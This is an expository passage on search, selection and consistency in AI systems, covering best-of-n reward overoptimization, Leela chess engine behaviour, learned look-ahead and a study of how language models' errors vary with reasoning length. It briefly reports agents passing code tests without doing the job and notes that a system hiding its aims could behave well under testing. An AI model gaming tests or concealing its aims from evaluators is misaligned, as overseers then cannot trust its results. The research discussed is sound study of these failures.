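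Researchers measure how far selection has moved the system from the model's ordinary behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which comes to

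$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If answers can tie, this is an upper bound. It gives 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so the divergence grows slowly even when the amount of computation grows quickly. The divergence also limits how much selection can improve the answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if true values are normal with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K can't raise the average by more than σ√(2K). For n = 100 that is 2.7σ, slightly above the 2.5σ that a perfect scorer achieves.

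Gao and colleagues measured what an imperfect scorer achieves. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. A language model from the GPT-3 series then wrote many answers to each prompt, and a proxy picked one. As n grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score could peak and then fall. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

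$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. If, say, α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best n would be about 150, and by n = 60,000 a third of the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, and a large enough sample will contain some very long answers.

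### Ways to limit the damage

The problem persists with a newer model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered questions with known answers, so accuracy could serve as the true score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the answer that a reward model scored highest gave 79.3% accuracy at the best sample size but 71.5% with 512 samples.

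Yu and colleagues' remedy is to penalize unusual answers. They train a second, lightweight network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The table gives accuracy at the best sample size and then at 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model | Both combined | Penalty alone |
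|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty makes a large sample much less harmful, but every figure is still lower at a sample size of 512 than at the best size. The last column shows that, on both sets of problems the penalty network was not trained for, picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model's score at all.

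A simpler remedy is to stop searching before the true score starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where this decline begins the *hacking threshold*, and their algorithm HedgeTune estimates it from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. HedgeTune can also tune selection rules that favor high proxy scores less strongly. One such rule, *soft best-of-n*, picks one of the n answers at random, giving an answer with proxy score r a weight of e^(λr). When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the rule nearly always picks the answer with the highest proxy score.

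HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true score either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true score, but it doesn't hold for all of them. If answers are good only when their proxy scores lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's ordinary output, or between the 99th and 99.9th, then a single sample is good 21% of the time, the best of eight 9%, the best of 100 54%, and the best of 10,000 almost never. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, which is probably the usual case. Still, a drop in accuracy at a moderate n doesn't guarantee that accuracy will keep dropping.

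Better data also help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and let each choose among up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the system knows nothing about the rest, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. If data are the limit, a thousand times more of them, from a thousand comparisons to a million, raises the gain by only about 41%. More samples without more data eventually add nothing, even with the best possible use of the data.

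In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy reached fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The close fit is a little surprising because real reward models generalise to answers that did not appear in any comparison.

Gao and colleagues point out that such experiments leave out another gap. The gold model is correct by definition, but real labels may differ from what people intend. A program that runs tests on code has no reward model to exploit, but the code can pass the tests without doing the job, which is how some deployed agents come to cheat on tasks.

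### Leela's endgames

This problem arises even in chess, where the rules define winning exactly. Leela's score was its expected result, and in a won endgame nearly every sensible move keeps a win almost certain. If a direct route to checkmate has an estimated value of 0.995 and a pointless rook move 0.996, Leela plays the rook move. Both moves win, so Shannon's perfect player would have no preference between them. Searching more doesn't help much, because better estimates bring the two values closer together.

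In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reported that Leela outclassed Stockfish in the middlegame, then gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames until the 50-move rule was about to make the game a draw. At that point it played properly and won. One would expect this from its score, because another wasted move changes the result only near the limit. On Leela's mailing list, a contributor to *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) called the endgame results quite good but the games "just ugly".

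Little was wrong with Leela's play by the score it was given, but people also wanted it to finish the game. Its indifference between winning moves may sometimes have lost it points too. A user in *Endgame analysis* thought that some Leela networks threw away wins when they had many ways to win, whereas Stockfish took the quickest. Conventional engines usually score a quicker checkmate higher, so their winning moves don't tie in the same way.

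The developers' solution was a *moves-left* estimate. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) explains that new networks would also predict how much longer the game would last, so that the search could favor the shorter route to a win. The developers hoped this would make the program shuffle its pieces less. The change required new weights and a new rule for choosing moves.

### Playing without a queen

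In odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An engine that starts without its queen will lose to perfect play whatever it does. If it could calculate everything, it would score all its moves as equally bad and, like Shannon's perfect player, have no basis for choosing moves that set traps, even though a human opponent might fall into one.

Joshi (2025) measured the consequences in *Search-contempt* by having Leela play a fixed opponent at queen odds. The middle column shows the win rate with the usual AlphaZero-style search, and the right-hand column shows the win rate with Joshi's modified search.

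| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Increasing ordinary search from 800 nodes to 20,000 made Leela win less often. Its operators had therefore limited search to about 800 nodes at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Higher limits make sense for smaller handicaps, because the best practical move is then closer to the objectively best one.

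The cause is the search's model of the opponent. Suppose one move sets a trap that wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 20% of the time. Early in the search, Leela might send 40% of its visits after the trap move through the opponent's mistake, so it values the trap at 0.40 and the quiet move at only 0.20. As the search continues, it finds the opponent's right reply and sends nearly all of those visits there. If only 1% still go through the mistake, the trap's value falls to 0.01 and Leela plays the quiet move.

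Search-contempt holds the simulated opponent's rate of mistakes constant. At each position where the opponent is to move, it searches normally for a set number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received and picks later replies at random in those proportions. In the example, 40% of the visits keep following the mistake, however long the search lasts. Leela still searches its own moves with the full budget. Joshi reports that the change gained the Leela bots about 150 rating points against people online.

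*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) graphed the results of many such games and suggested that more search would be an easy way to strengthen the bot, since deep search favours the machine. A commenter replied that until recently Leela had played worse with more than about 1,000 rollouts, because it would "refute its best ideas".

The developers had also tried other ways to adapt Leela's play to its opponent. One was a *contempt* setting, which adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss for the rating gap between the players, as described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). It worked for knight odds but poorly for larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when bishops were missing, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

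The developers then changed the weights by training a network on odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* explains that the two sides never swap colours in these games, so the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match at knight odds in which the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. The engine Komodo Dragon had previously scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters at the same odds.

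At queen odds, these versions of Leela are better at beating people because they play moves that a perfect opponent would punish. These moves don't make them more exploitable in the sense used here, because even perfect play would lose to a perfect opponent.

In both columns of Joshi's table, the extra search presumably brought Leela's moves closer to the best ones by the score it was using. Ordinary search scores a move by its result against the best replies, and search-contempt scores it by its result against a fallible opponent. Only the second score keeps tracking the chance of winning the actual game as the search grows. At 20,000 nodes, "it is trying to win this game" therefore describes ordinary Leela less well than at 800, and "it is trying to do well against perfect replies" probably describes it better.

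## Whether coherence comes from search or from training on its results

Leela improved at odds games both because Joshi changed its search and because its developers trained a new network. The effects of search and training are harder to separate in ordinary chess and Go, because programs like AlphaZero train on the results of their own searches. When such a program evaluates positions consistently, the cause may be the search it has just run or the millions of earlier searches whose results it was trained on.

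### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so at first its estimates mean nothing. As Silver and colleagues describe it, training then repeats the same steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a tree search before each move.
2. For each position, it stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, the result.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to those shares and its predicted result comes closer to the real one.
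4. The program plays more games with the adjusted network, so each search starts from better guesses.

Let z be the result, v the network's prediction, s(a) the share of visits that went to move a, and π(a) the network's probability for that move. Apart from a penalty on large weights, step 3 reduces

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a s(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. The search finds that A loses a rook a few moves later, so 600 of its 800 visits go to B and 200 to A. The cross-entropy term in the training loss, which compares the network's probabilities with these visit shares, is then 1.75. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave A 0.25 and B 0.75. Training moves the network part of the way toward those probabilities. The next time a similar position comes up, the search considers B early and can use more of its visits to examine what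 follows.

The search has only a small advantage over the network at any one time. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the search makes new games slightly better than those already in the training data, and the program drops old games as new ones arrive. Repeating this process many times takes the network from random moves to superhuman play.

The network copies the search's conclusion. For *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained new networks for Leela on stored self-play games. In early experiments, the type of network that had guided the searches in those games made almost no difference to the new networks' strength, and they concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more. If every search misjudges some kind of position, the network learns that misjudgment too.

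### Is this self-modification?

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become coherent, so it matters whether AlphaZero is self-improving. In one sense it is, because training on its own games greatly changes how it plays, without human examples or advice.

But AlphaZero never decides to change itself. People wrote the learning rule, which stays the same throughout, and the search covers only moves in the game. Unlike Omohundro's robot, AlphaZero doesn't examine its own code or protect its goal.

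The answer depends on what counts as the program. If it includes the training code, the stored games and the network, its code is fixed and the weights are part of its memory, much as AIXI's beliefs change while its formula stays the same. The network alone changes at every training step. The narrower definition is more useful for a question about added search, because giving a finished engine more time doesn't train it further.

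AlphaZero's scope stays the same wherever one draws the boundary. After training, it had the same list of moves and the same definition of a win, so if this is self-improvement, it improved only the program's chess.

### How far training can replace search

Training can do in advance some of what search does at play time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and rated the snapshots on a scale anchored to a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

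On the largest board, Jones also varied the search from 1 node per move to 512. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. If T is the computation spent on training and P the computation per move, players of equal strength lie along a curve where

$$P\propto T^{-1.18}$$

because 10^1.18 is about 15. At this rate, going from 1 node to 512 is worth about 200 times as much training. The trade has limits, since search can't go below one node and each snapshot's strength levels off as its search grows.

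Training uses computation once, whereas search uses it at every move. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each move takes 15. If ten times as much training cuts each move to 1 unit, it adds 9 million units up front and saves 14 per move, so it reduces total computation after about 640,000 moves.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. If Hex worked that way, extra computation would give a player more chances at a good strategy without making its judgments more consistent. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence unless it appears in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago,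 but Elo ratings can't show whether consistency grows at the same rate.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated AlphaZero and Leela at chess with and without search. The first column of ratings is for playing the move to which the network gives the highest probability, and the second is for choosing a move by the results the network predicts.

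| Program | Move probabilities only | Predicted results only | 400 rounds of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Tree search raises AlphaZero's rating by 693 points over playing from its move probabilities alone, and Leela's by 566. But Leela comes within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with a full search when it chooses moves using only its predicted game results.

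Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of their own to predict Stockfish's evaluations. It reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament and 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level in that pool. The network plays "chess without search" only in the sense that the search was done earlier, when Stockfish searched 15.3 billion moves to produce the training data. Those searches would take about 24 years if run one after another. Training didn't transfer all of Stockfish's strength to the network, since Stockfish scored 2711 at the setting that produced the data.

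Newer networks do better with a single evaluation per move. Monroe and colleagues' network scored 2374 this way, against 2096 for an older Leela network of about the same size. Evaluating the position after every legal move raised the new network's score to 2466 but took about 20 times the computation. The new network added a little over 100 points to the full engine with search, compared with 278 without search. The two figures come from different tournaments, but a smaller gain with search makes sense because search would have caught some of the older network's mistakes.

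*CHSM8* (2026) reports that ChessLFM, another recent chess network, gained about 310 points from its own search while taking 30 times as long per move, or roughly 60 points per doubling of time. Two of the three networks that *CHSM8* introduces are still slightly stronger without search than ChessLFM is with it.

### Search during training and search during play

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two uses of search more directly, through an experiment with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. The team removed search from different parts of the program in eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scored each version from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (the full program).

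A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and did no other search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using deeper search to compute the targets raised the score to 68.5%, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most during learning, by providing better targets and leading the program to more useful situations. They also tested trained agents in unfamiliar mazes and found that planning could make up for small changes if the model was good enough, but did not produce strong generalisation by itself.

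In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) removed search from self-play. They started with Monroe and colleagues' network and trained it on games in which it chose moves directly. The best version gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. The training run was short and the network was already very strong, so the result doesn't show how much self-play without search could achieve.

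Training the network on chess puzzles alone raised its accuracy on a test of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points. Training can improve one ability while weakening others. Adding search can also lead to worse moves, as it did at queen odds, but it leaves the network's knowledge intact, so lowering the search budget brings back the better moves.

### Strong play that doesn't finish the game

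Ruoss and colleagues' network plays strong chess without search but pursues a win unsteadily. It sorts winning chances into 128 equal bins, so all moves with a winning chance above about 99.2% fall in the top bin. In one game, a much smaller network from the same study could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower mate. These networks have no memory of earlier moves, so they may also switch between winning plans from one turn to the next, and they sometimes failed to win at all.

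The researchers addressed the problem by using the search of another program, Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, they played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

This seems to show that search supplies the persistence, but the training data also contributed to the failure to finish games, because they gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%. Leela had a similar problem in won endgames even though it searched heavily. A network trained to value quicker checkmates more highly might have finished its games without search.

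The network also couldn't recognise a draw by repetition, because its input leaves out earlier positions, and more training on the same input can't fix that. The researchers added a check of the game record to detect repetitions on the next move, but the network still couldn't plan to avoid one further ahead.

### Whether networks learn to look ahead

A network that chooses moves without an external search might still carry out something like a search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a 15-layer Leela network that keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

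The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. Then they copied the internal activity for one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first. In the example, if the network chooses the knight move because of the later rook move, replacing the activity for h4 should make the knight move less likely.

Disturbing the network's activity on the square where a piece would land on the third ply had a large effect, equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, this was more than three times the largest effect from any square not directly involved in the first move or the alteration. One part of the network often carries information from the third ply's square back to the first's. A simple classifier could read the best move two plies ahead from the network's activity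 with 92% accuracy.

A commenter on Jenner's forum post about the work, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that pattern recognition would produce the same results. The network could have learned that the knight move works when the king is on h8, a rook can reach the h-file and no bishop can block the check. Disturbing h4 would then disrupt the pattern, since that square is part of it. The commenter's test for real look-ahead was whether the network could handle combinations it had never seen.

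Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorising particular squares and running a general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The mechanisms were much rarer in ordinary positions than in the selected puzzles. Jenner also distinguished look-ahead, which may follow a single line, from search, which compares several.

Later work found some signs that chess networks compare lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied puzzles with two promising lines and found that disturbing the squares used in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh ply, though they were weak by then and varied greatly with the type of position. This doesn't fully answer the commenter, since a network could recognise two patterns at once. Lin, Jin and colleagues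 (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a Leela network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one of their positions, White has an immediate checkmate that a one-ply search would find, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

Even when the network finds the right move internally, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer of a Leela network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. In most of these, the correct move was a sacrifice, a check or a capture, and the network usually played something quiet. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counteract its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

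In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose. Training on millions of search results had therefore not made its move probabilities agree with its predictions. A program could avoid the mistake with a one-ply search, making both moves on an imaginary board and comparing the predictions.

The evidence for internal planning is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot always undo a bad push. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that reuses its internal state from one step to the next. The network's developers gave it no search procedure, but its internal activity contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan improved over the first few steps of a level. The network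 sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute, and the researchers found that training rewarded this. The network could also be extended to puzzles much larger than those it trained on, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised patterns.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and marks obstacles with negative values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found plans that develop step by step in a Sokoban agent, and preliminary signs of the same in a small version of Pac-Man.

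In these networks, training and search are hard to separate. Training built the planning procedure into the weights, and running that procedure for extra steps then improved the plan without changing the weights. A fixed network can therefore pursue a goal more effectively when it has more time, provided it learned during training how to use that time.

### Why self-play can leave a player exploitable

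In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an idealised form of self-play, in which each new player is the best reply to the average of all earlier players, leads to play that nobody can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first player always plays rock, the next two play paper and the three after that play scissors. The move then keeps rotating every three players, provided that each tie between best replies is settled by switching. After 100 players, the average is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the best reply to this mixture gains only 0.01 per round.

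In rock-paper-scissors, training each player only against the latest one instead produces a cycle, in which paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Each player wins every round against its predecessor but loses every round to its successor, so exploitability never falls below 1. Such a game is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Jones points out that Elo ratings assume this doesn't happen, so they are uninformative for a game like rock-paper-scissors.

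AlphaZero's training is closer to the second procedure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that an agent trained against its current self can overfit. This does less harm in chess than in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who stops losing pieces will do better against almost everyone. But imperfect players can still form cycles. In Go, the adversary that sets the cyclic trap beats KataGo, which beats human amateurs, who beat the adversary.

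The ideal procedure also requires an exact best reply, but a network learns mostly from positions that its games reach. A trap that appears only after ten unusual moves, each with a one-in-ten chance of being played in self-play, would come up about once in 10 billion games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, so it would probably never see such a trap. Searching deeper before each self-play move might not help, because the search concentrates on moves the network already rates highly.

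Miłosz and colleagues found that their network settled on a single opening line in self-play when the training objective had no term to keep its choices varied. When it sampled moves from its own probabilities, its typical chance of producing the whole solution to a five-move checkmate fell to 7% of its earlier value. Yet its rating barely changed, and its top-ranked moves solved more four-move checkmates than before, so neither measure would have revealed how many alternatives it had stopped considering.

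### Which gains belong to search alone

Consistency is the gain most clearly due to search. With the same weights, Leela contradicted itself far less often when it searched more, whereas Stockfish's better evaluation brought no comparable gain. The puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected suggest that this is because even a one-ply comparison can expose a disagreement that remains after training.

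Training probably improves consistency too, because the network learns from searches that are more consistent than it is. A direct test would compare the consistency of snapshots from one training run that need different amounts of search to reach the same rating. Jones's Hex players would suit this test well, since their moves can be compared with perfect play on those boards.

Exploitability depends more on training than on search, because search finds many tactical mistakes but may do little to correct a shared error in the network's evaluations. More self-play won't reliably fix that error if the games never reach the positions where it matters.

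It is harder to tell whether goal pursuit comes from search or from training. The rules of the game and the training data determine what counts as success, and search then finds moves that do better by that standard. But a trained network may have learned something that only correlates with winning in most positions. Jenner wrote that the look-ahead results could not show whether Leela is really "trying" to win or pursuing some closely correlated objective. If Leela is pursuing a correlated objective, a longer search will make it more effective at doing so, except where the search reaches finished games and the rules determine the actual result.

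## Whether longer reasoning makes language models more consistent

A chess program that searches the same position twice with the same settings will usually choose the same move. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The simplest way to test its consistency is therefore to ask the question again and compare the answers.

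Hägele and colleagues did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out how language models fail. A model that pursues a wrong goal should make much the same mistake every time, while an incoherent model's mistakes should vary.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Averaging a model's answers over many attempts removes the part of its error called *variance* and leaves the part called *bias*. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model's weights fixed and repeated the question, so the variation came from randomness in generating the answers and, in some tests, from differences in the sample questions in the prompt.

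For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let f be the model's answer on one attempt, written the same way, and f̄ the average over all attempts. If ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

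*Error incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. The table shows made-up results for four models that each attempt the same question ten times. The right answer is A.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A twice, B eight times | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A twice, B three times, C three times, D twice | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 46% |
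| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the second and third rows are equally accurate, but one has a higher error incoherence because it spreads its mistakes over three wrong answers. The model in the last row is by far the most accurate of the four, and it also has the highest error incoherence. If a model's mistakes on a question are all the same wrong answer, its error incoherence on that question equals its accuracy.

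For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows the same trends. For software tests, which a program either passes or fails, the measure is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed.

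### The models and tasks

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading reasoning models when the research took place in summer 2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them.

The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They also fixed bugs in real software for SWE-bench, which uses tests to check each fix, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the Anthropic and OpenAI models could split their probability among the answers, so they didn't have to guess when they were unsure.

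Some of the safety questions had no single right answer, so the researchers could measure the variance of the answers but not their bias. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the lists differed.

### Errors vary more when models reason longer

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error incoherence was higher for the questions with longer reasoning. With a few exceptions, answers to open-ended safety questions also varied more when the reasoning was longer. In an example that the researchers chose for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

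Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Average accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, they found the same difference between attempts with more and fewer actions.

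One critic suggested that the questions, rather than the models, could cause this difference. If a short argument can make only answer B look right, while longer arguments can make A, C or D look right, then the short attempts would agree and the long ones would differ, whichever model was answering.

Another, more general reason for caution is that nobody assigned these lengths. People who take unusually long over a crossword clue are more likely to end up guessing, but that doesn't mean the extra time makes them guess. Similarly, a model may write more when it is already confused.

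### Larger budgets and pooled answers

Measuring the effect of extra reasoning requires setting the amount deliberately. Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budgets on GPQA using the settings that the companies provide. Accuracy rose, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fall was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts, where the longer attempts were more incoherent.

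Variance is error multiplied by error incoherence, so it must have fallen wherever both fell. Added search therefore seems to have made repeated attempts agree more for most of the models.

The companies don't publish how their budget settings work. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget probably gives a model more chance to notice an error and backtrack. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error incoherence.

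Pooling answers had a much larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.74 to about 0.02 and the error incoherence from 46% to under 3%. The error would still be 0.88, because averaging doesn't correct the model's bias toward wrong answers.

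Hägele and colleagues note that pooling is often impractical for agents, because many actions are irreversible. A system that can average 32 answers to a science question can't do the same with an email, because it can't undo each attempt after sending it.

### Model size and the imitation optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, which have different weights. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest questions error incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. On both multiple-choice tests, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

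In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an *optimiser*, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. The function was

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b)$$

This describes a bowl with its lowest point at b. In the experiment, x had four dimensions, and the matrix A made the bowl curve 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another. The optimiser moved a fixed distance downhill at each step. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to write out the next step digit by digit. They then gave each network new starting points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

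Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This conclusion may not hold because of how the experiment measured variance. The networks always wrote the most likely digit, so the variance came from differences between starting points rather than randomness between attempts. Suppose a network always stops halfway to the lowest point. If the starting points surround the lowest point, the places where the network stops will average out close to it. The measured bias would then be low and the variance high, even though the network fails in the same way every time.

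### The criticism and the revision

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be nearly perfect, but the measure would count almost all of its error as incoherent. It would also count a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer as fully coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is partly random, and that a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors would seem incoherent despite playing perfectly.

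The critic also thought the paper's emphasis on model size was selective. Its abstract reported that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments error incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The critic accepted that the paper could honestly report a link between error incoherence and task length. In the imitation optimiser, the small networks had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

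One of the paper's authors replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also named two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

In a longer reply, one of the researchers argued that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would still be reassuring. When it did something wrong, other copies would probably not do the same thing, so its mistakes would be less likely to serve one goal. But error incoherence describes only the errors that a test brings out, and the critic answered that a system hiding its aims would behave well during the test, so its few visible errors could be random whatever its aims were.

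The researchers revised both the paper and its accompanying blog post. They originally wrote in the abstract that models become more incoherent as they reason longer, but now write that the models' failures become more incoherent. They also changed a heading in the blog post from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". In the abstract, they still mention that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, although in the blog post they call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent.

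Error incoherence helps describe how a model fails, but it can mislead about consistency as defined here. In the table, the model that chose A nine times contradicts itself far less often than the model that spread its answers over four options. Its error incoherence is nearly twice as high, but its total variance is correctly lower.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

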